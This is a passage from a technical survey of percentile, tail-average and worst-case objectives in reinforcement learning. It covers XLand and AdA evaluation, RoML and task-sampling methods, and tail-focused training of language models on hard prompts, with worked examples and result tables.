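Recent work has moved to larger problems in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed data set. A common approach is to train an ensemble of N models on the data and maximise the k-th lowest return among them, which estimates the k/N quantile. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) objects that this puts all the weight on a single model, so the agent can adjust its pessimism only in jumps. The objection is strongest for small ensembles. With seven models, the lowest return corresponds to a guarantee level of about 86%, and no choice of k gives 95%. With thousands of posterior samples, neighbouring models have almost the same return, so the jumps hardly matter. The paper instead merges several distributions into one posterior with many peaks and uses the data to determine the degree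 of pessimism within a fixed range. This gives finer control, but a designer who wants to guarantee a result at the 95% level would still have to check that level separately.

The percentile update is also used outside fixed data sets. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) puts a posterior quantile into the Bellman equation, the recursive equation for values, and updates the Dirichlet posterior as the agent gathers experience. A low quantile makes the agent avoid actions it knows little about, while a quantile above the median makes it seek them out.

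Other methods do not optimise a percentile. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds uncertainty sets over the estimated values of actions instead of over transition models. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) maximises the return averaged over the posterior, and allows a new model to be drawn at every step. If those draws are independent, the errors average out within each run. For the machine that had survived eight steps, this gives the mean model's return of 5.26. Drawing one model and keeping it for the whole run gives an average return of 6.08. The 90% guarantee was only 3.30, and maximising either average does not specifically protect it.

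When the states can be listed, the best method for getting a percentile guarantee currently depends mainly on the size of the problem. With about ten states and up to 100 sampled models, branch and bound finds the best policy for the sample within minutes. With tens or a few hundred states, the percentile update is a better starting point because the work per sweep grows only with S² × A × (number of models). Given the soft-robust results, it is also worth computing a policy for the average and keeping whichever policy has the higher percentile on fresh draws. For continuous states, ensembles are the practical option, but Lobo and colleagues had not tested their update there, and a small ensemble cannot by itself support a strict guarantee.

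## Percentiles over a distribution of tasks

In 2021, Stooke and colleagues used task-level percentiles to measure and select the agents they trained in XLand. They cite Filar, Krass and Ross's 1995 article and Delage and Mannor's 2010 article as precedents, and write that they apply similar ideas to a distribution over tasks instead of the outcomes of individual policies. That contrast fits the 1995 article, but Delage and Mannor had already replaced the outcomes of runs with a distribution over models, which is much closer to what Stooke and colleagues did.

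### XLand and the trouble with averages

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players. The world is a small 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres and pyramids. The game gives each of up to three players a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. A task lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and a player earns 1 at each step when its goal holds and 0 otherwise. The agent receives a first-person image and its own goal, but not the other players' goals.

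Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁶ layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. There are too many results to inspect one by one, so they needed a summary, and they had several objections to the mean. Normalising scores keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating the mean, but rare failures stay hidden. An agent that scores 1 on 97% of tasks and 0 on the rest has the same mean as an agent that scores 0.97 on everything.

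They also object to averaging because XLand has no true distribution of tasks. This is a weaker argument for percentiles, because a percentile depends on the distribution too.

The minimum does not depend on how common each task is, and no average over the same tasks can be lower. But if even one task is impossible, every agent's minimum is zero, and the designers cannot tell whether training is making progress. Stooke and colleagues wanted a measure that favoured agents that fail completely on few tasks and are competent on many, and that ranked broad ability above narrow skill.

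### From rewards to 51 numbers

The measure starts with one goal g. For an agent π,

perf(π, g) = min over co-players of [average over worlds of R(π)],

where the minimum covers both the co-players' policies and their goals. The score is then

score(π, g) = perf(π, g) / norm(g),

where norm(g) is the highest value of perf that any known agent, or any random mixture of known agents, achieves on that goal. Game theorists call this value a Nash equilibrium value.

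Mixtures matter in games like rock-paper-scissors. In XLand's version, each player can hold a yellow, purple or black sphere, and each colour beats one of the others. Suppose the only known agents are three specialists, each of which always picks up a different colour. Each specialist gets no reward against the co-player that beats it, but a mixture that chooses one of the three at random wins a third of the time against any of them, so the normaliser is a third of the full reward. An agent that looked at the co-player's sphere and picked the colour that beats it would win every time against the same co-players, so it would score 3 until the designers updated the normaliser.

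The measure reveals failures tied to particular goals, but it obscures failures tied to particular worlds because it averages each goal's score over worlds. If an agent succeeds in nine worlds out of ten whatever its goal is, and fails in the tenth, it scores about 0.9 on every goal and therefore at every percentile.

The last step sorts the scores across goals and records the kth percentile for every whole number k from 0 to 50. The 0th percentile is the agent's score on its worst goal, and the 50th is its median score. If the 5th is the lowest percentile with a positive score, the agent earns some reward on at least 95% of goals. One agent is better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more. This rule, called Pareto dominance, leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

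### Three agents and ten games

Suppose agent A scores 0 on two games and 1 on the other eight. Agent B scores 0.3 on all ten, and agent C scores 0 on six and 1 on four.

| Agent | Mean | Percentiles 0 to 19 | Percentiles 20 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are incomparable, because B is better up to the 19th percentile and A is better from the 20th. B is better than C at every percentile up to the median, although its mean is lower. If all 101 percentiles were compared, B and C would also be incomparable, because C would score 1 from the 60th percentile upwards. Stooke and colleagues stopped at the median so that an expert in fewer than half of the games would rank below an agent of broader ability.

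Sorting the scores also discards which game each one came from. Suppose agent D fails games 1 and 2, agent E fails games 8, 9 and 10, and each scores 1 on the rest. D dominates E, but only E can play games 1 and 2, so a designer who discards dominated agents would lose that skill.

Changing the normaliser can undo a ranking even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. Suppose one agent earns 100 and 60 on two goals, another earns 50 and 80, and the best known result on each goal is 100. Dividing by the best known results gives sorted scores of 0.6 and 1 for the first agent and 0.5 and 0.8 for the second, so the first agent dominates. If someone trains an agent that earns 200 on the second goal, the sorted scores become 0.3 and 1 for the first agent and 0.4 and 0.5 for the second, and neither dominates.

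### Where the percentiles enter training

The learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network to raise the expected discounted return on the tasks the agent is currently practising. Percentiles are not part of this objective, but they influence which tasks the agent practises and which agents survive.

Each agent has its own filter for new practice tasks. Before accepting a task, the system runs the agent and a random-action policy on it ten times each. It accepts the task if the agent rarely scores high but usually beats the random policy by some margin, and the random policy does badly. With one possible setting, the filter rejects a task if the agent scores above 450 out of a possible 900 in any of its ten runs.

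Nobody knows the best thresholds in advance, so Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents with different ones. Every 100 million steps, the system compares the agents on a separate validation set, using only three of the 51 numbers, the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. An agent can replace another if all three are at least as high and their sum is more than 1% higher. The system then copies the better agent's weights, thresholds and practice tasks to the other, and randomly changes some of the thresholds.

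Choosing a teacher for the next population, or generation, requires a single number. New agents spent their first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, and from the third generation on, the best agent was the one with the highest 10th percentile. By this rule, agent B in the table would be chosen over agent A, whose mean is 0.8, because B's 10th percentile is 0.3 and A's is 0.

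Early agents rarely earned the ordinary reward, so the designers instead rewarded the first two generations for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. They selected these agents by participation rather than by percentiles. Participation is the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward.

Stooke and colleagues tested the parts of this system by removing them. Replacing the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's 10th percentile by about 20%, and removing the task filter lowered it by about 65%. These results support filtering tasks and evolving the filter. They do not show whether selecting agents by percentiles works better than selecting them by mean score, because the team did not run a version that used the mean.

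### The results of 2021

The test set had 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each played with seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The co-players included one that never moved and one that acted at random. The test worlds and games did not appear in training. The score averages over worlds and keeps only the worst co-player, so each agent gets one score per goal, or at most 1,678 scores.

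| Result on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Median | 0.79 | 1.12 |

The 10th percentile more than tripled, while the median rose by about 40%. Part of the gain came from the switch to the ordinary reward, because the agents of the first two generations had not been learning to keep a goal satisfied. The median could exceed 1 because the test set used the same co-players and normalisers throughout, and the final agents outperformed those that had set the normalisers.

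Participation of 95% also means that the lowest percentiles were still zero at the end. A designer who tracked only the minimum would have seen no progress in five generations, which is a practical objection to using the minimum.

Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks on which no agent earned a reward. Nearly all required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a bug had placed the object out of reach. The researchers judged all of these tasks impossible even for a human. If the impossible tasks make up 5% of the set, then an agent that scored at least 0.82 on 90% of all tasks, as this one did, scored at least that on about 95% of the solvable ones.

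The agent did worse on 42 tasks that the team wrote by hand. Its average return was 585, at least 65% of the best possible, but it earned nothing on six of the tasks. In one, it had to build a ramp to cross a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no such traps. In another, it had to lead a co-player to a target floor. The agent learned this task in about 30 minutes of extra training, so the task was clearly solvable. The abstract's claim that the agent scores reward on every evaluation level that humans can solve therefore holds for the generated test set but not for the handwritten one. A high 10th percentile is evidence only about tasks like those in the test set, and choosing that set is a separate problem.

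### Tasks compared with models

The task-level and model-level criteria both take an average and then a percentile, although XLand takes a minimum over co-players between the two steps. In Delage and Mannor's problem, the probabilities over models come from a prior and data, while XLand's designers set the probabilities over tasks. They gave equal numbers of test games to different degrees of competition and balance between the players, and to different numbers of options and relations in the goals. Running more tests gives a more accurate estimate of the percentile but does not make the hard tasks rarer.

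XLand agents also receive their goal at the start, which can remove the conflict between objectives. Suppose one action earns 1 in 80% of tasks and 0 in the rest, a second earns 1 only in the tasks where the first earns 0, and a third earns 0.6 in every task. If an agent doesn't know its task, the most it can guarantee in 80% of tasks is 1, by taking the first action, and the most it can guarantee in 90% is 0.6, by taking the third. An agent that knows its task can always choose the action that earns 1, so the same policy has the best mean, minimum and result at every percentile.

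With perfect learning and full information, the choice of percentile would not affect the policy. It matters in XLand because one network of limited size has to learn every task in limited time, and because the co-players' goals are hidden. In Delage and Mannor's problem, the conflict would remain even with unlimited computing power, because the same policy has to be used for models with different best actions.

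Delage and Mannor's criterion uses the raw return, so a model in which even the best policy earns little counts as a bad case. XLand's score adjusts for this by normalising the agent's result against the best known result on the same goal. The raw return therefore suits an owner who needs a certain income, while the score suits a researcher who wants to know where an agent falls short of what is achievable.

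### AdA and the 20th percentile

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. It also added rules to XLand that turn objects into other objects when, for example, two of them touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment to discover them. It gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between them. At first it resembles an agent that does not know which model is true, but by the last trial it may have found out.

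Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks and counted only the reward in the last trial. They divided this by the best last-trial reward of a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA matched the copy, whose reward may be well below the best possible. In a separate set of handwritten tasks, humans could solve a few that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object to move another.

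They usually summarise the scores with the 20th percentile, which they describe as a lower bound on performance for 80% of the games. They prefer it to an average because it rewards covering many tasks instead of improving on a few outliers. They report that their findings hold across a range of percentiles.

Bauer and colleagues varied the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters and found that size made the most difference at the 20th percentile, with a less clear effect at the median. The same was true of a longer memory and of a larger pool of training tasks (25 billion instead of 200 million). They used one training run per setting for these comparisons, which they justify by the low variation they saw between runs.

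AdA's training relied less on percentiles than its predecessor's did. Bauer and colleagues dropped the evolving population and chose practice tasks by other means, such as an estimate of how far the agent was from its best possible result. They kept the idea of dominance but applied it to the number of trials when choosing training settings. They computed each agent's median score on 30 handwritten tasks after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials. One agent ranked above another only if its score was no lower at any of these points and higher at one or more, so an agent could not make up for a poor first attempt by learning quickly afterwards.

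Researchers without DeepMind's resources can run similar experiments on a smaller scale. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) provides an open-source version of XLand in a simple grid world, with millions of ready-made tasks.

### Reporting the low end since 2024

Many evaluations still report an average. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, takes a plain mean of normalised scores over its agents and tasks. Others also measure the worst results, which can change the ranking. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, the language model GLM-5.2 had the highest average of the AI agents, but Qwen3.7-Plus had the fewest complete failures, scoring zero on 38% of tasks. Human workers scored zero on 29%. The 20th percentile, AdA's usual summary, would have been useless here because it is zero for every model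 and for the humans, so the choice of percentile has to suit the difficulty of the tasks.

*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) compares two agents on 62 tasks at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The 10th percentile therefore depends on only about six results. According to the paper, the change in a percentile from one agent to another also differs from the same percentile of the changes on individual tasks. If one agent scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two tasks and another scores 0.8 and 0.2, all of their percentiles are equal, although the agents differ by 0.6 on each task.

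Research on automatically generated training levels has moved towards the tail average, which can also serve as a training objective. The protocol in *No Regrets* (2024) draws 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, runs the agent ten times on each, and selects the levels with the worst results. It then reruns the agent on those levels and reports the average success rate from the new runs. It also compares different methods' success rates on each level, which recovers information lost when levels are sorted by result.

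The second set of runs is necessary because some levels have the worst results partly because of bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark for four-legged robots, measures this bias in a simulation of 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four runs. The mean success rate of the worst quarter is estimated at 0.19 when the same runs are used to select and evaluate the levels, and at 0.49 when separate runs are used.

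An agent that succeeds half the time on every level fails all four runs on about 6% of levels and succeeds exactly once on another 25%. The worst quarter consists of the 6% with a success rate of 0 and another 19% with a rate of 0.25, which gives the lower figure, a mean of 0.19. Percentiles have the same problem, since the observed 10th percentile would be 0.25 even though no level is harder than any other. Estimating an agent's low percentiles therefore requires many runs on each task as well as many tasks.

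Impossible tasks and unknown maximum scores also remain a problem. The robot benchmark reports a separate result for solvable levels, counting a level as solvable if any run of any method has succeeded on it. This excludes hard levels that no method has solved yet, so the set may grow as methods improve, much as XLand's normalisers rose.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, sets a baseline b and a ceiling c for each task and converts a result r into

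score = (r − b) / (c − b),

cut off at 0 and 1. Its 26 ceilings vary in kind. Six are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle, while others are engineering estimates, targets that the task's authors set, or the best known result plus a margin. The cut-off prevents scores like XLand's median of 1.12, but it also hides any case in which an agent exceeds an estimated ceiling. A low percentile across such tasks mixes shortfalls from a known maximum with shortfalls from somebody's estimate, and a change in the estimates can move it even if the agents stay the same.

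## Training agents for their hardest tasks

DeepMind used low percentiles to choose among its XLand agents, but each agent still learned by raising its average return. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) puts the low end of the task distribution into the training objective. The paper is about meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent uses its first few episodes on the new task to work out what kind of task it is.

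Let V_z(θ) be the expected return in task z of a policy with parameters θ. The agent maximises the tail average over tasks,

J(θ) = the mean of V_z(θ) over the worst share ε of tasks.

With ε = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as ε shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Greenberg and colleagues avoid optimizing for the worst case because some bad results, such as a fatal outcome in certain medical treatments, are unavoidable. XLand's designers avoid it for much the same reason.

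### Why any baseline works

An agent that maximises its mean return usually learns from the policy gradient

∇E[R] = E[(R − b) · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)],

where b is a baseline, a reference level for judging each run. The baseline does not change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all possible runs always add up to 1. But a good baseline makes the estimates much less noisy, so most modern algorithms train a second network, the critic, to supply one.

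The baseline can't be chosen freely when the objective is the tail average over runs. The trainer then uses only the runs below some percentile q, and changing the policy changes their total probability, so the baseline b doesn't cancel. Tamar and colleagues showed in 2015 that only b = q gives the right gradient.

Suppose an agent takes a bad action with probability θ = 0.2 and earns 4, and otherwise earns 10. The worst half of its runs has a mean return of 10 − 12θ, so the true gradient with respect to θ is −12. The percentile q is 10, and the gradient estimate from the runs below it is 2 · (4 − b), where b is the baseline. Setting b to q gives the correct value of −12, while setting it to the mean return of 8.8 gives only −9.6. If the baseline comes from a critic that wrongly predicts 3, the estimate is +2, and the agent learns to take the bad action more often.

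Greenberg and colleagues prove that a tail average over tasks does not have this problem. The designer draws the tasks independently of the policy, so changing the policy doesn't change how likely a hard task is. Within each hard task, the trainer uses all the runs, good and bad. If the same choice between 4 and 10 arises inside a hard task, the gradient there is (4 − b) − (10 − b) = −6 for any value of b.

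A change of policy can still move tasks into or out of the worst share ε. But the share's total probability is fixed, so tasks that enter replace others of equal probability. For a very small change of policy, the tasks that swap all lie at the boundary and have the same expected return, so swapping them does not affect the tail average. The gradient of J is therefore the mean of the ordinary gradients over the worst tasks. The proof assumes that expected returns vary continuously from task to task.

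### CVaR-ML and RoML

CVaR-ML applies the theorem directly. It samples N tasks, runs the agent M times on each, and passes only the runs from the worst εN tasks to an existing meta-learning algorithm, so at ε = 0.05 it discards 95% of the data.

RoML, short for Robust Meta RL, avoids this waste by sampling hard tasks more often and training on all of them. It chooses them with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the parameters φ of a task distribution after every batch:

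1. Draw a batch of tasks from the current distribution, and train the agent on all of them.
2. Pick out the worst fifth of the batch. If more than a fifth of the tasks fall below the ε-percentile of the original distribution, take all of those instead.
3. Choose a new φ that makes such tasks more likely, giving each task a weight equal to its original probability divided by its current one.

The weights correct for the sampler's bias. If it draws a task four times as often as the original distribution would, each draw of that task has a weight of one quarter. The rule in the second step stops the sampler from concentrating on the single worst task once it has reached the intended tail.

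The designer has to know the original task distribution, control which tasks the agent trains on, and choose a family of distributions for the sampler. In the robot experiments, Greenberg and colleagues used a family whose density on a task variable x between 0 and 1 is proportional to (x/(1 − x))^(2φ−1). The density either rises or falls over the whole range, so the sampler can favour heavy robots or light ones, but not both. If the hard tasks lie at both ends of the range, RoML's training distribution will not match the tail it is supposed to represent.

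### A bridge in the rain and three robots

The first experiment was a navigation problem in which the short route to the goal crosses a bridge over an abyss. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and its intensity varies between tasks, so the agent has to infer it. Greenberg and colleagues set ε to 1% and compared their methods with VariBAD, a meta-learning algorithm that maximises the mean. VariBAD's agent took the bridge and occasionally fell. CVaR-ML and RoML both learned to take the longer, safe route. RoML learned it much sooner, and its average return stayed competitive. Once RoML's agent had learned to avoid the bridge, the rain no longer mattered, and the sampler drifted back to the original distribution.

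The next experiments used a simulated cheetah, humanoid and ant. The tasks varied in the target speed or position, the robot's mass, or several physical properties at once. The table gives some of the results with VariBAD as the base algorithm, over 1,000 test tasks and 30 random seeds. The tail average covers the worst 5% of tasks.

| Environment | Tail average, VariBAD | Tail average, CVaR-ML | Tail average, RoML | Mean, VariBAD | Mean, RoML |
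|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | −202 | −897 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| Cheetah, mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Cheetah, body | 835 | 76 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | – | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant, position | −500 | – | −454 | −229 | −224 |

CVaR-ML failed in every cheetah environment. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that it kept too little data from each batch, but they also report that much longer training did not help. Another likely cause is that they ran each sampled task only once per batch (M = 1). Choosing the tasks with the lowest returns then means choosing the worst runs, which can include an easy task because of an unlucky run and miss a hard task because of a lucky one. The theorem does not cover this case, and the critic's baseline can bias the gradient again. RoML is safer because it trains on every run in the batch and uses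 the results only to choose later tasks.

RoML raised the tail average in all 18 comparisons, 12 with VariBAD and 6 with another base algorithm, PEARL. The gains ranged from 17% when the cheetah's mass varied to almost nothing in one PEARL experiment, where the tail average rose from 1,140 to 1,141. The mean also rose slightly in five of the 18, perhaps because training on hard tasks helps with the others. In most cases the mean fell, sometimes by much more than the tail average rose. With PEARL and varying body properties, the tail average rose from 800 to 808 while the mean dropped from 1,655 to 1,437.

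The sampler also has to adapt as the agent learns. Greenberg and colleagues tried a simpler version that ran 100 tasks at the start, kept the five on which the agent did worst, and trained only on those. It did worse than RoML in all four environments, and worse than plain VariBAD in three.

### A better estimate of the boundary

*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar method, DR-MAML. It builds on MAML, which looks for starting parameters from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. DR-MAML first adapts the network to each task in a batch and estimates the percentile that separates the hard tasks from the rest. It then updates the starting parameters using only the hard tasks. The paper describes this as a game in which a leader picks the worst tasks and a follower improves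 on them, and gives conditions under which it converges.

Their improved version, DR-MAML+, replaces each loss with a small bell curve, adds up the curves, and takes the percentile of the resulting smooth distribution, rather than reading it off the sorted losses. In a regression test, this gave a more accurate percentile than sorting. But according to their theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to the width of the bell curves, which can't be right in general. As the width goes to zero, the smooth distribution turns back into the sorted list, so the error approaches the error from sorting, which is generally not zero.

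They tested DR-MAML+ on a simulated robot that has to reach a point in a plane, with ε = 0.5 and four training runs.

| Method | Mean return | Tail average (worst half) | Best half, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | −21.1 | −29.2 | −13.0 |
| DR-MAML | −19.6 | −28.9 | −10.3 |
| DR-MAML+ | −19.2 | −28.4 | −10.0 |

DR-MAML+ improved the tail average by only 0.8, or about 3%, while the reported spreads were 1.37 for MAML and 0.86 for DR-MAML+. With four runs, this could easily be chance. The mean improved more convincingly, by 1.9, but the last column shows that most of this came from the easier half of the tasks, which the method was not designed to help. The better percentile estimate accounts for only 0.5 of the tail gain. DR-MAML+ also had an advantage in data, because all the methods made the same number of updates, and a method that discards half of its tasks has to run twice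 as many tasks to do that.

### Predicting which tasks are hard

The obvious way to train on ten tasks from the worst tenth is to run the agent on about 100 tasks and discard the other 90. Since 2025, a group of researchers mostly at Tsinghua University has tried to avoid these runs by predicting their results. In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025), Wang, Xiao and colleagues train a small network on the losses from earlier batches. The network uses a new task's description, such as a robot's mass, to predict the loss and how uncertain that prediction is. Their method, MPTS, draws a pool of candidate tasks and trains on the ones with the highest weighted sum of predicted loss and uncertainty.

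The predictions are rough. In a simulated moon landing where engine strength varies between tasks, the correlation between predicted and true results peaked above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MPTS is a biased substitute for the tail average, but it needs no additional runs.

A larger pool should make it easier to find hard tasks. Instead, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found that MPTS collapsed on a walking robot when the pool was eight times the size of the batch. If difficulty rises steadily towards one end of a range, the hardest eighth of the candidates all come from roughly the last eighth of that range, and the agent stops practising everything else. Their method, PDTS, adds a bonus for tasks that differ from one another, which makes a pool of 64 times the batch usable. They compared it with RoML in two of the cheetah environments,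 with PEARL as the base algorithm:

| Tail average, worst 5% | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, body | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Cheetah, mass | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

The designer no longer sets ε directly in these methods. A pool of 64 batches would correspond to training on the worst 1.6% of tasks if there were no diversity bonus, but the bonus means the training objective has no exact tail share. The results therefore have to come from a separate test like this one.

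*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a delay in the predictions. MPTS learns how hard each task was for the current policy, but uses this to choose tasks for the next policy, for which different tasks may be hard. The new predictor takes the latest batch of tasks and losses and forecasts the losses after the coming update. It learns from pairs of consecutive recent batches. The table shows the tail average over the worst 10% of tasks, from ten training runs.

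| Environment | Uniform sampling | Running every candidate | MPTS | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, speed | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reaching arm | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| Moon landing | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
| Ergo-Reacher arm | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

The new predictor beat MPTS in every row of the table, but only the moon-landing result is clearly beyond chance. The difference of 26 on the walker is about 1.3 standard errors. On the moon-landing task, running every candidate and training on the worst ones gave a tail average of 96.8, about half of what uniform sampling achieved. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure in their moon-landing test, and explain that choosing only the worst tasks does harm when many of them are unsolvable.

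### Hard prompts for language models

Unsolvable tasks are an even bigger obstacle when the agent is a language model and each task is a prompt, such as a maths problem with a checkable answer. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and gives each one the advantage

A = (reward − mean reward for the prompt) / (standard deviation of those rewards).

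If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *POPE* (2026) reports that training on such problems stalls even with large batches or longer runs. With eight answers per prompt, a model gets a mixture of right and wrong answers 99% of the time if its success rate is 50%, but only 8% of the time if its success rate is 1%.

For language models, Wen and colleagues therefore switched from selecting the hardest prompts to selecting those with a predicted success rate near 50%. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy on the harder version of the test was 55.7%, compared with 51.1% for uniform sampling. This selection method is a way to learn faster on average, and they report no tail average for prompts.

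Selection of this kind depends on good estimates of difficulty. One earlier approach keeps a separate estimate for each prompt, but *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) argues that these go out of date when the model rarely sees each prompt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines how far researchers can trust such difficulty labels. For example, if a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, eight independent attempts will all fail 43% of the time, so the prompt may look impossible.

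Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, come closer to a worst-case objective. They group prompts by the model's recent success, and an adversary gives more weight to the groups with the highest average loss. Compared with GRPO, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 9% to 13% in relative terms, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. However, the loss differs from the failure rate because, when every answer to a prompt is wrong, the advantages are zero and only a penalty for drifting from the starting model remains. This may help explain why the weight moved to prompts at the edge of the model's ability.

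*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit tail objective. It groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by the number of correct answers. Bundles with scores in the lowest 20% get extra weight, those between the 20th and 80th percentiles get normal weight, and the top 20% get none.

This percentile is taken over runs, not tasks. Suppose a model always fails a fifth of its questions and always solves the rest. Its success rate on the worst fifth of the questions is zero, but the worst fifth of the bundles still averages about 2.7 correct answers out of five. The theorem of Greenberg and colleagues does not apply here, so Ren and colleagues use percentiles of the bundle score as baselines.

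Bundling also produces nonzero advantages for a question with only wrong answers, which Ren and colleagues argue solves the problem of zero advantages. But these advantages depend on the answers to the other four questions, so they carry no information about which wrong answer was closer to correct. The benefit may instead come from more varied answers, which give the model more chances to find a correct one. Ren and colleagues found that answers stayed more varied during training than with GRPO.

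With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.65% on six hard maths benchmarks, compared with 43.87% for DAPO, the next best method, and 40.41% for GRPO. About 1.7 points of its lead over DAPO come from three more correct answers across two 30-question competition exams. The training curves are better evidence for the tail objective, because RiskPO's mean reward was almost the same as GRPO's while its average over the lowest scores was clearly higher.

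## Percentile, tail average or worst case

RoML trains agents on a tail average over tasks, while DeepMind chose among its XLand agents by percentiles. Ranking the same policies by tail average and by percentile can give opposite orders, and ranking them by worst case can give a third.

With twenty equally likely cases (runs, models or tasks), a 90% guarantee allows a policy to miss its target in two of them. Policy A gets −100 in one case and 10 in the other nineteen. Policy B gets 8 in one case and 9 in the other nineteen. In a second problem, one case is unsolvable and every policy gets 0 in it. In the other nineteen cases, policy C gets 10 and policy D gets 1.

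| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 8.95 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Percentile (90% guarantee) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Tail average (worst two cases) | −45 | 8.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | −100 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first problem, A is better only when judged by the percentile. By every other measure, avoiding a loss of 100 is worth giving up one point in most cases. In the second, the worst case is 0 for both policies, so a designer who looks only at the worst case cannot tell a good policy from a poor one.

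Behzadian and colleagues recommend the percentile over the average return partly because the resulting policy is less likely to fail catastrophically when the model is wrong. That is often true, but not in the first problem, where maximising the percentile selects the only policy that can lose 100, while maximising the mean selects B.

### Goals that are met or missed

The percentile suits goals for which one miss is as bad as another. Suppose the driver whose gate closes in 60 minutes finds the back roads shut, and the only alternative to the motorway is a coast road that always takes 61 minutes. The motorway takes 40 minutes on 80% of days and 90 on the rest. At an 80% guarantee level, the percentile is 40 minutes for the motorway and 61 for the coast road, so the motorway is better by this measure, and it gets the driver to the gate in time on 80% of days. The coast road is better by tail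 average and by worst case, which are both 61 minutes against the motorway's 90, even though a driver who takes it always misses the plane.

The designer could instead set a reward of 1 for catching the plane and 0 for missing it. If a policy misses with probability f, its tail average is 1 − f/ε when f is below ε, and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0.1, a driver who misses one plane in ten scores 0, the same as a driver who misses them all. Directly maximising the probability of success avoids this problem.

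Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give two more goals of this kind. A trader wants to avoid a margin call, which is a broker's demand for more collateral, and a robot's owner wants to avoid movements that destroy its parts. Tangri and Calliess argue for setting a hard limit on the probability of such an event and maximising the reward within that limit. The usual alternative is to add a penalty to the reward, but tuning the penalty can require too many resources, and guessing it can produce an unsafe policy.

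A percentile promise is also easy to check, because the owner only has to count misses. A policy that keeps a 90% promise should miss about 100 times or fewer in 1,000 cases. The tail average over the same cases depends on the size of the 100 worst results, so a single result of −100,000 would lower it by about 1,000. Hau et al. point out that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, kept value-at-risk for credit value adjustment, an allowance for the risk that a trading partner defaults. The committee did so because of value-at-risk's advantages in backtesting, which compares past forecasts with what happened.

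Impossible cases do not affect a percentile as long as their share is no larger than ε, which is why XLand's designers preferred percentiles to the minimum. The tail average can also distinguish between policies when some cases are impossible, as the table shows for C and D, but only if the tail includes possible cases too. At a 95% guarantee level, the tail contains only the impossible case, so both policies have a tail average of 0, although their percentiles are still 10 and 1.

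### How bad the failures are

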